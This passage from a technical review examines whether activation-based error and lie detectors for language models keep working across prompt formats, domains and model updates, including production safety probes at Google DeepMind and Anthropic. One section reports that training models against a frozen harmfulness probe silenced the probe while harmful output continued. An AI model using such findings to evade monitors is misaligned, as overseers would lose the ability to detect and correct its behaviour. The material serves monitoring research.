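The new format also changed the order of the model's answer. In JSON, the model wrote the element's identifier before its visible text, but in the numbered list it wrote the identifier afterward. By the time the researchers intervened, the model might already have written "Search", and steering would then have had to make it choose an identifier that did not match that text. A direction with the same causal role in both formats could therefore have fixed fewer errors in the list. Steering before the model writes the visible text would test this explanation.

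Whatever the reason, the result shows that one successful intervention doesn't guarantee robustness. Although the tasks and identifiers stayed the same, the direction lost about a third of its steering effect and much of its accuracy as a detector when the prompt format changed. Nothing in the JSON results indicated that this would happen.

The researchers did not put a purely correlational signal through the same change, and such a signal might have lost even more. The result therefore does not show that causally validated signals are as fragile as correlational ones. The researchers also tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, one alternative format and one type of error. That error, naming a missing button, is quite different from an error such as misstating the law.

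### Step-by-step prompting and H-neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi, whose H-neuron classifiers transferred poorly between domains, also compared direct answers with answers to prompts that told the model to think step by step. With the step-by-step prompts, the average AUROC within a domain rose slightly, from 0.783 to 0.806. In 6 of the 30 combinations of model and domain, the model gave identical answers to both prompts. Detection improved in 18 of the other 24 and worsened in 6.

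Trivia accounted for nearly half of the total gain. On trivia, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 in Mistral-7B but fell from 0.805 to 0.698 in Llama-3.1-8B. The 0.995 is surprisingly high for trivia errors, and step-by-step prompting may have introduced an easier cue, such as whether the model reached a final answer.

The selected neurons changed too. For trivia, their number rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5-mini and fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-4B. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that step-by-step prompting moves the signal to different neurons. But the selection was unstable even with the same prompt. When they changed only the random seed, two classifiers shared 47% of all the neurons that either selected, which would be about 64 neurons if each selected 100. The overlap between prompts would have to be clearly lower than this to show that the prompt matters.

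They also fitted a new classifier for each prompt style, so their results show that a usable signal exists under both styles, but not that one detector would work for both.

### Instructions that change the truth direction

Poulis and colleagues tested a much smaller change. They placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and compared probes trained on these prompts with probes trained on the bare statements. For simple facts, the two sets of probe directions were almost orthogonal. Ordinary cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences, but the probes trained on bare statements also became much less accurate at some layers when the question was present.

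Different wordings of the question, however, produced closely aligned directions. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts when the statements stood alone, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 when an instruction to judge correctness came first. Such an instruction may therefore help a detector generalize, provided that the same kind of instruction is present in training and in use.

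Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found a similar benefit. Their probes transferred well from plain statements to short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly when more conversation followed it. Transfer improved greatly when they ended every conversation, in both training and testing, with the same request to consider truth and lies. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, though less, so some of the gain came from giving every prompt the same ending. They centred the activations separately for each format, so their results concern the direction and not the alarm threshold.

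An instruction to lie is a harder test. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) compares how models judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the neutral instruction and 10% under the deceptive one. Probes could predict the model's "True" or "False" answer under all three instructions.

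Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves the factual signal and that later layers turn it into the opposite answer. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction and used the model's output as the label, so their probes do not establish this. A probe trained under the neutral instruction might still give reversed scores under the deceptive one.

Long and colleagues' sparse-autoencoder features give clearer evidence of an internal change. In Llama, average feature activations under the truthful and neutral instructions had a cosine similarity above 0.95, while those under the deceptive instruction diverged sharply in layers 10 to 16. The researchers did not alter these features, so it is unknown whether the features cause the false answers.

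### Signals that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations to right and wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, asked with no earlier conversation. They then reused the direction after telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving two examples of inverted answers. The direction scored false answers as more factual than true ones, much like the probes that reversed when users expected falsehoods.

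The researchers refitted the direction with opposite-day examples in the training data and tested it in other conversations. It still worked on general science questions but reversed on questions about the topic under discussion. In one conversation, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The direction's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, which the model had begun to get wrong, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

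Replaying a prepared script had a similar effect to having the model write the conversation itself. The effect was much smaller after a clearly fictional story. It was also somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, so it is unclear how often such reversals occur in ordinary use.

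They also steered the model along a direction that predicts, before the model answers, whether it will say "yes". With no earlier conversation, this made the model more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say no, but after a conversation about consciousness, the effect was much the same as with no earlier conversation. They had used a different direction to test detection, so the experiment does not show whether that direction's effect on answers would also reverse.

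### Training across several formats

Adding opposite-day examples did not protect the direction in later conversations, but other mixtures of training data have worked better. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes flag falsehoods when a model plays a character such as a flat-earther. They placed true and false answers after the same character prompt, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. In a second test, the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. For example, the instruction was to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

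The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Training data | Character prompts | Formatting conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, affirmative and negated | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Similar statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Chat statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes almost always ranked false answers that followed instructions above true answers that did not. Von Klinski and colleagues tested seven other existing probes, and six of them also scored below 0.4 on the formatting conflict. These probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, which usually coincides with truth because developers train models to answer truthfully.

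The character prompts were absent from the training data, so the score of 0.976 is evidence of transfer to an unseen format. The perfect score on the formatting conflict is weaker evidence, because the training data already contained true answers that broke an instruction. The probes also differed in more than format, since the chat probes read a different token from the plain-statement probe and the last probe was trained on an additional topic.

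A probe that passes known tests can still fail new ones. In Gemma 4 31B, an existing probe that asks the model whether it has just lied was nearly perfect on the formatting conflict and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 with character prompts. The tests used only questions that the model answers correctly by default, so they did not cover facts that it recalls incorrectly.

Training on balanced formats has also helped a different kind of probe, which predicts whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that such a probe classified 94.5% of ordinary prompts as tests after researchers rewrote them in a benchmark format. When the training data included both kinds of prompt in both formats, the rate fell to 7.2%. The test used the same two formats, so it does not show how the probe would handle a third.

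Another approach is to change how the probe represents activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. Reducing trivia prompts to a minimal form lowered the AUROC of standard probes by 11.1 percentage points but lowered the AUROC of anchored probes by only about 1. If the anchors also use the new format, a shift that affects all activations alike may partly cancel out. However, these probes predicted which option was correct rather than whether the model's own answer was wrong.

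Some detectors of real mistakes still work when the prompt changes, without any special training. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly but incorrectly under other prompts with the same meaning. Probes trained on errors from one of these prompt settings lost less than 5% of their performance on another. This is good evidence that error signals can survive modest rewording, at least when the model knows the answer and the task is still answering short factual questions.

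None of these studies trained an error detector on several formats and then tested both its detection and its steering effect on a new one. The web-agent experiment would suit this test. Researchers could fit one direction on JSON alone and another on both JSON and numbered lists, then test both directions on a third format, such as a table. They should also include a direction that detects hallucinations equally well in JSON but has little effect when used for steering. If AUROC fell less in the table format for the direction with the larger causal effect, that would support the causal view in the setting where its theory is most likely to apply.

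## Whether error signals survive a change of model version

Updating a model changes its weights, unlike changing the prompt format. If the law firm's vendor replaces its model with a newer version that has the same architecture, the old detector will still run but may no longer detect errors.

Researchers have tested transfer between models in three ways, each of which measures something different. Let $h_M(x,a)$ be the activations of model $M$ when it processes question $x$ and answer $a$, let $a_M$ be $M$'s own answer, and let $w$ be the weights of a detector fitted on model $A$.

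| Test | Detector's score | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse on a later version $A'$ | $w^\top h_{A'}(x,a_{A'})$ | The same coordinates still carry an error signal |
| Mapping to a different model $B$ | $w^\top T\,h_B(x,a_B)$ | $B$ has a similar signal, and the map $T$ finds it |
| Reading $B$'s text with $A$ | $w^\top h_A(x,a_B)$ | $A$ can judge text that it did not write |

A test that matches the firm's situation would reuse the old detector on the new model version. Many studies instead fit a new detector on each version, which shows that each version has a usable signal but not that the old detector would find it.

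### H-neurons in chat and base models

In the most direct test of reuse, Gao and colleagues applied the H-neuron classifiers they had fitted on six chat models to the corresponding base models, without refitting. To get comparable short answers from the base models, they ended each question with an "Answer:" cue and cut off the output at the first line break. AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA.

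They reported AUROC and dropped the original alarm threshold because chat training often changes the size of activations. Suppose a detector's scores average 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 0 then catches 84% of wrong answers and flags 16% of right ones. If an update raises every score by 1.5, the detector ranks answers as well as before and AUROC stays at 0.92. But the same threshold now flags 69% of right answers, which would make the detector almost useless to a law firm that kept the old threshold.

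The experiment does not show how much accuracy the classifiers lost when they were moved from the chat models to the base models. Gao and colleagues compared them only with guessing, not with classifiers refitted on the base models or built on random neurons. In the chat models, classifiers built on random neurons had reached 62% accuracy on TriviaQA, so part of the signal may be easy to find almost anywhere in the network. The experiment also tested transfer from a chat model to its predecessor, whereas the firm needs a detector that works on the successor.

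Gao and colleagues also measured how much chat training changed each neuron's input and output weights, and ranked all the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). The average across all neurons is 0.5. H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and more than 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. The researchers conclude that chat training largely preserves the mechanism of hallucination. The evidence is strong in Mistral-Small, but an average near 0.58 would mean that H-neurons changed only slightly less than other neurons. A neuron's activation can also change even if these weights stay the same, because it depends on the neuron's gating weights, which the researchers did not compare, and on the input it receives from earlier layers.

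### Neurons shared by Gemma and MedGemma

Cavus and colleagues selected nine H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B using TriviaQA and seven in its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using BioASQ. Three neurons appeared in both sets. Random sets of these sizes, drawn from 348,160 neurons, would share about 0.0002 on average.

Random selection is an easy baseline to beat, since the method may favour certain neurons whatever the task. A more useful comparison is with the overlap when less of the setting changes. The table gives the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets:

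| What changed between the two selections | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Only the sample of training data (Gemma, TriviaQA) | 0.47 |
| Only the sample of training data (Gemma, BioASQ) | 0.69 |
| The dataset (Gemma, TriviaQA and BioASQ) | 0.29 |
| The dataset and the model | 0.23 |

Changing the model as well as the dataset lowered the overlap only a little, which suggests that medical training preserved much of the selected signal. However, the last two rows differ by a single shared neuron. The shared neurons may also detect refusals, which counted as wrong answers in both models. Cavus and colleagues fitted a new classifier on each model and did not test either one on the other model, so the overlap is only indirect evidence that a reused detector would work.

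### What further training changes

Further training may affect some kinds of error signal more than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on factual, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8B and 70B Llama base models, but 0.59 in the 8B chat model and 0.62 in the 70B chat model. The directions for sycophantic lies and for the other falsehoods were also less similar in the chat models, and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

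The researchers fitted and tested each probe within one model, so they did not test whether a base-model probe works on a chat model. Still, the result suggests that a detector reused after an update might catch false recall but miss more of the answers in which the model gives in to a user. A check on trivia alone would not reveal this. Some of the fall may come from the examples, because the lies in the sycophancy dataset are cases in which a model changed its answer, and chat training may alter which answers a model changes.

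Fine-tuning on a particular task can also alter the choice between reading activations and reading outputs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three chat models on each of three question-answering datasets. They used three parameter-efficient methods, which train only a small number of weights. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 6.1 percentage points. They then fitted a new linear probe on each fine-tuned model and compared it with detectors that use only the model's output. The table shows the average change in AUROC for the probes and for one output-based detector, the probability of the whole answer:

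| Model | NQ-Open: probe | NQ-Open: probability | TriviaQA: probe | TriviaQA: probability | SQuAD: probe | SQuAD: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.05 | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.11 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

Answer probability became a better detector in every case, as did methods that sample several answers and measure their agreement. Detectors based on the entropy of individual tokens had mixed results. The probes improved in some cases and got worse in others, including for all three models on NQ-Open.

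These changes can reverse the choice of detector. In Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, the probe scored about 0.10 higher than answer probability before fine-tuning and about 0.06 lower afterwards. Hu and colleagues link the gains in output-based detection to answers that vary less in length across samples. Showing the original model examples of short answers did not produce the same gains on NQ-Open or TriviaQA, but this does not prove that the reduced variation in length caused them.

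The study does not test reuse, because it fitted a new probe to each model version. But a frozen probe would rarely outperform one fitted to the new activations, so it would probably have lost at least the 0.02 to 0.05 that the new probes lost on NQ-Open. The most informative layer sometimes changed too, as on SQuAD, where it moved from layer 13 in the original Mistral-7B to between layers 18 and 22 in the fine-tuned versions. This may matter less than it seems, since neighbouring layers often work about equally well.

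### Training a model against its own detector

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to lower the score of a probe for harmful content. This is a harder case than that of Hu and colleagues, who did not train their models to influence a detector. When the researchers kept the probe frozen, it stopped flagging the models' responses, but the models continued to produce harmful content. A newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless responses, so the information remained in the activations.

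Training can lower a probe's scores by moving every activation in the direction $-w$. If harmful and harmless responses move equally far, the gap between their scores stays the same, but both scores fall below the alarm threshold. The researchers report that the activations also rotated during training, which could make the probe worse at ranking responses as well as making its threshold unreliable.

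The models continued to behave harmfully after training lowered their scores along the probe's direction, which suggests that a high score was not necessary for this behaviour. But training also changed the models in other ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of lowering the score.

The frozen-probe result concerns harmfulness, and factual errors may behave differently. Ordinary updates also don't train the model to lower a detector's score, so they should degrade the detector less. The risk is greatest when a developer uses an error detector as a training signal and then monitors the result with the same frozen detector. Continually updating the probe during training worked much better than freezing it. It reduced harmful and dishonest responses, and newly fitted probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as before.

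### Moving a detector to another model family

Moving a detector between unrelated models is harder because there is no reason to expect their coordinates to correspond. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one model's raw activations and applied them directly to another's. Across five pairs of models, AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, which is close to guessing.

This failure is weak evidence about whether the models have similar error signals. Suppose model $B$ represents everything exactly as model $A$ does but stores the coordinates in a different order. A detector from $A$ would probably fail on $B$ even though the two signals are identical, and it would work if a map $T$ first restored the order. To handle vectors of different lengths, Deng and colleagues spread each model's coordinates evenly over a longer vector and filled the gaps with zeros, which does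 not align coordinates by meaning. Linear maps like those that Sadeghi and Becker fitted can preserve most of a probe's performance between model families.

CHORD does not need a separate map to each new model because it relies on relations within a model's activations. For instance, the distance between two tokens' activation vectors does not depend on the order of the coordinates. A simple detector that used such distances to weight the tokens' activations scored 0.62–0.67 on unseen models. The full method divides the activations into blocks by layer, token and coordinate, and learns which relations between blocks predict errors. During training, it repeatedly treats one source model as unseen and favours changes that improve detection on it.

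In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues trained detectors on models from two families and tested them on models from a third. On the unseen models, four existing detectors averaged about 0.5, while CHORD averaged about 0.8. The best training-free methods averaged 0.71 to 0.74 on most of the models. CHORD's advantage depended on both of its main components. On Llama-3.2-3B, its average fell from 0.79 to 0.69 without the learned relations and to 0.71 without the special training procedure, about the same as the best training-free method.

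CHORD may work partly by detecting difficult questions. Different models often fail on the same questions, and the training and test questions came from the same distribution. A detector that recognised obscure trivia could therefore work on a new model without detecting any sign of that model's own errors. A baseline given only the question would show how much of the result this explains. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a detector can be useful on an unfamiliar model when the questions are similar to those it was trained on.

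### Reading another model's text

A detector can also stay on its original model while that model reads text written by another. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to find invented names, dates and citations in long answers. A language model with web search labelled each item as supported or unsupported, and its labels matched a person's in 84% of 50 checks. For each of five models, the researchers then trained a linear probe together with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights.

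When one of these models read another's text, AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score for text by the same model. Obeso and colleagues infer that the detectors mostly capture signs of factuality that do not depend on the model. This inference is reasonable if they mean signs that a reader can find in the text. The test does not show that the models share an internal error signal, because it never uses the activations of the model that wrote the text.

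Suppose that model $B$ outputs the wrong legal deadline and nothing in its activations marks the mistake. A detector on model $A$ could still flag the error, because $A$ may have learned the correct deadline and may process the false one differently. If both models had learned the same false deadline, the detector might miss the error.

Two other results fit this explanation. Larger models were better readers, probably because they had learned more of the relevant facts, although they also had more adapter weights to train. All the detectors did better on text from smaller models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that this is because text from larger models contains correct facts that a smaller reader cannot verify. A more informative test would use only questions that the reader gets wrong. If detection still worked, the reader's knowledge of the right answer could not explain it.

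Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, reached a similar result on TriviaQA with three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Their method inserts a few trained vectors into a model's input and applies a linear probe to the resulting activations. They trained each detector on its own model's answers. The detector built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model, was usually the best for each model's answers, so the size of the model reading an answer mattered more than whether that model had written it.

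Each detector nevertheless tended to do best on its own model's answers. This may be because a model's activations contain information about how it produced an answer, which another model reading that answer lacks. A simpler possibility is that the detector had learned from answers in the same style. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a detector on another model's answers and checking whether it still did best on its own model's.

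A detector that works on text from a new writer may still fail on a new task. Mrykhin and Malykh also trained detectors on two datasets at a time and tested them on a third, using Gemma as both writer and reader. AUROC was 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medical exam questions and 0.52 on arithmetic. Obeso and colleagues had better results with mathematics. Their linear probes, trained to find unsupported entities and wrong trivia answers, scored 0.85 and 0.86 on maths problems in two Llama models. A method that measures disagreement between sampled answers scored 0.85 and 0.79, so the probes had a clear advantage in only one of the models.

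### Causally validated signals across versions

None of these studies compares causally validated signals with correlational ones across model versions. Gao and colleagues showed that H-neurons still predict hallucinations in base models, but they scaled the neurons only in chat models. Ferrando and colleagues used entity features from a base model to control refusals in its chat version, but they did not test a frozen error detector on both. Deng and colleagues, Obeso and colleagues, and Mrykhin and Malykh tested detection without altering the signals to see whether errors changed.

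The theory of invariant prediction also gives less reason to expect error signals to survive a model update than a new prompt format. The theory requires errors to arise from their causes in the same way in both settings. This may well be true for a new format, which leaves the network unchanged. Further training changes the network, and an intervention on the old version cannot show which of its mechanisms remain.

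A signal can keep its causal effect and still become a worse detector of errors. The earlier flag $U$ was on for the half of the questions that had unfamiliar names. The model's error rate was 80% when $U$ was on and 10% when it was off, which gave $U$ an AUROC of 0.85. Suppose that an update teaches the model to decline 90% of the questions with unfamiliar names but leaves both error rates unchanged among the questions it answers. Out of 100 questions, it now answers 5 with unfamiliar names, of which 4 are wrong, and 50 with familiar names, of which 5 are wrong. $U$ is on for 4 of the 9 wrong answers and 1 of the 46 right ones, so its AUROC falls to 0.71. The model gives fewer wrong answers and $U$ still causes errors, but $U$ detects them less well because most of the remaining errors have another source.

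A direct test could use a base model and its chat version, or two successive releases with the same architecture. As in a test across domains, researchers would match signals by AUROC and measure their causal effects, both on the old version. They would then use the frozen signals to score the new version's own answers. They would also need to refit each detector on the new version to distinguish a signal that has disappeared from one that has moved.

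If the signals with larger effects in the old version lost less AUROC in the new one, intervention results would help a firm choose a detector that was likely to keep working after an update. Repeating the ablations on the new version would show whether the causal effects had persisted too. If only the signals that remained causal still detected errors well, the firm would have to repeat the interventions after every update, which would probably be harder than testing the detector directly.

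## What this means for relying on internal error detectors in deployment

Suppose the law firm's model answers 10,000 questions a month and gets 10% of them wrong. On familiar questions, the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The firm then starts using the model in a new area of law, where the detector flags only 20% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones.

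| | Familiar questions | New area |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 800 | 200 |
| Right answers flagged | 900 | 1,350 |
| Total alerts | 1,700 | 1,550 |
| Alerts that are correct | 47% | 13% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 200 of 8,300 (2.4%) | 800 of 8,450 (9.5%) |

The number of alerts falls by only 9%, so nobody watching alert volume would suspect that the detector now misses four errors in five. To find out, the firm needs lawyers to mark fresh answers. Marking only the flagged ones is not enough, because the share of correct alerts would also fall to 14% if the detector worked as well as before but only 2% of answers were wrong. A random sample of 200 unflagged answers would contain about 19 errors if the detector had failed, and about one if errors had become rarer.

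### Thresholds that fail while AUROC stays high

The detector in this example barely separates right answers from wrong ones in the new area. But an alarm can also fail when the detector still ranks answers well, as in the earlier example where an update raised every score.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known examples, flagged 12–27% of the real prompts, depending on the model. Setting the thresholds on real traffic reduced this to 3–5%. Equally small samples of real traffic gave better thresholds than the curated prompts did, so the main problem was the kind of prompts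 used, not how few there were.

Even with the corrected threshold, the same detector caught only 0.2% of one family of attacks in Llama-3-8B, despite an AUROC of 0.918 on that family. If every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed would catch none of the attacks. Llama-2 came close to this extreme, with detection of the same family rising from 11% to 100% when the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Invented case citations could likewise all score just below the law firm's threshold, so the firm needs to know what share of each important type of error the detector catches at the threshold it will use.

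A change in writing style can be enough to move a probe's best threshold. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that assess medical statements. For one model, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across language registers.

A detector that works within each domain can still rank answers wrongly when domains are mixed. If legal answers generally get higher error scores than trivia answers, correct legal answers may outrank wrong trivia answers. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports two scores that did well in most individual domains but had AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.60 on one grade of factual error when the researchers pooled the domains.

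Small numerical differences between servers are a much smaller concern. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. Only 0.076% of verdicts at the end of the prompt changed.

### Recalibrating on a small labelled sample

Recalibration leaves the detector alone and changes how its users interpret its scores. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a score $s$ into a probability of error:

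$$p(\text{wrong}\mid s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}.$$

It needs labelled answers from the new setting, but only to estimate $a$ and $b$. In the earlier example of a model update, scores averaged 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If 10% of answers are wrong and the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the correct values are $a=2$ and $b=-2.2$. When the update raises every score by 1.5, $a$ stays the same and $b$ falls to −5.2. Without that correction, a score of 2.5 would suggest a 94% chance of error, when the real chance is 45%.

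Only two numbers need to be estimated, so a small sample can help a great deal. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a confidence estimator that does not read activations. About 100 labels from an unfamiliar domain cut its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, from 0.271 to 0.050. The medical probes improved less, from 0.341 to 0.135, so their scores were still poor estimates of probability.

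A correction fitted on as few as 16 labels from the new domain can work better than one fitted on another domain. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines language models that grade other models' answers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, a correction from another domain increased the squared error of its probabilities by 0.052, while one fitted on 16 labels from the new domain reduced it by 0.052. These figures come from a single grader, but direct recalibration also helped in a further test with eight others.

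If the firm needs only an alarm, it can set the threshold at the score that 10% of correct answers exceed. With $n$ correct answers in the sample, the standard error of the resulting false-alarm rate is about $\sqrt{0.09/n}$. That is 4.5 percentage points for 45 correct answers and 1.6 for 360.

Platt scaling preserves the order of the answers as long as $a$ is positive, so it cannot restore a lost ranking. It would help the H-neuron classifier, whose threshold failed on biomedical questions although its AUROC stayed at 0.81. It would do little for Vaddi and Vaddi's classifiers, whose AUROC averaged 0.56 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi recommend calibrating detectors for each domain, but with an AUROC that close to chance, the firm would need a new detector.

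A well-calibrated detector can still be poor at telling wrong answers from right ones. For example, a detector that used the average error rate as every answer's probability of being wrong would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't identify which answers were wrong. In *HalluScan* (2026), the best-calibrated of the methods compared had an AUROC of only 0.527.

Methods that avoid labels from the new setting are less dependable. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes one that corrects confidence scores using unlabelled questions. When the researchers moved it from school maths to harder competition problems, one version improved the scores at first, but did slightly worse than no correction after they doubled its fitting data. They leave the choice of version to a test on labelled data.

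Sometimes no threshold will meet the firm's requirements, and knowing this in advance is useful. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a procedure for robot models. The procedure sets no threshold if the calibration data cannot support the requested error rates, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. A rival method always produced a threshold, but met its false-alarm target on unfamiliar tasks in at most 21% of runs. The first procedure did much better on those tasks, although its formal guarantee does not cover them.

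### Probes in production at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of activation probes built for production. These probes detect harmful requests and exchanges rather than wrong answers, but unfamiliar inputs are a problem for them too.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The most damaging change was from short prompts to prompts that contained whole code repositories and often exceeded 900,000 tokens:

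| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

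Averaging over tokens dilutes a short signal. A 500-token request makes up less than 0.06% of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but it still divides its weight among all the tokens in the prompt. The rolling-window version averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. This fixed most of the failure without training on long prompts, which had raised training costs by a factor of 22. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a stray high score. One related design flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

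The new design still missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns, even though the training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization needs both a suitable architecture and diverse training data.

A law firm whose error detector was trained on short answers could have a similar problem when it moves to long memos. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short trivia answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the loss was less than 0.05. Long answers are therefore the better training data if the firm can afford to label them.

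Both companies also combine probes with a slower classifier. In Google DeepMind's version, the probe classifies clear cases and sends about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost of sending everything to Flash, though the error bars were wide.

Anthropic's probes began as a way to save computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier built from a smaller model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier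 0.45. In a month-long trial on production traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's summary of the system puts the added computation at about 1%.

The combination worked well partly because the probe and the classifier made different mistakes. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. For example, two detectors that each separate wrong from right answers by one standard deviation each have an AUROC of 0.76. Adding their scores raises it to 0.84 if their noise is independent, but only to 0.77 if the noise has a correlation of 0.8.

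These systems are good evidence that probes can be useful, low-compute first-stage filters, but weaker evidence about error detectors. A second classifier can often recognise a dangerous request from the text alone, but it may have to look up a statute to tell that a description of the statute is false. Error detection is easier in one respect, because ordinary factual errors don't adapt to a monitor as attackers do.

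### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies for a detector that fails in a new setting have different costs and leave different gaps:

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Train on many domains | Labels from varied sources | Errors unlike any in the training data |
| One detector per domain, with routing | Labels for every domain, plus a router | Questions that fit no domain |
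| Refit after each model update | New activations and a fresh test sample | New subjects and formats |
| Add output confidence | Almost none | Errors the model makes confidently |
| Check answers externally | Searches, computation or expert time | Errors that never reach the checker |

Training on many domains is usually the best starting point for a probe. Liu and colleagues needed only a few examples from each dataset, so the main difficulty is finding enough different kinds of error. But more variety does not guarantee better detection of every kind. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of their detector's reference prompts with examples of an attack it was missing in Llama-3-8B. Detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 79% to 73%. In Mistral-7B, the same change did not improve detection of the target attack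 and cut detection of the others from 47% to about 10%. The firm should therefore recheck detection of every important type of error after adding training data for one of them.

Separate detectors for each domain make sense when domains are stable and easy to recognise, but the gain over joint training may be small, as it was in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. A router can also send a question to the wrong detector, and some questions may fit more than one domain, such as a question about tax fraud, which involves both law and finance.

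After a model update, a firm can refit its probe without labelling a whole new training set. It can run the new model on old answers whose labels are already known and fit a new probe to the resulting activations. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama-3.1-8B as on Mistral's own, with AUROC differing by at most 0.02. The firm would still need fresh answers from the new model to set the threshold and look for new types of error. Keeping the old probe unchanged is particularly risky if the developer has trained the model against it.

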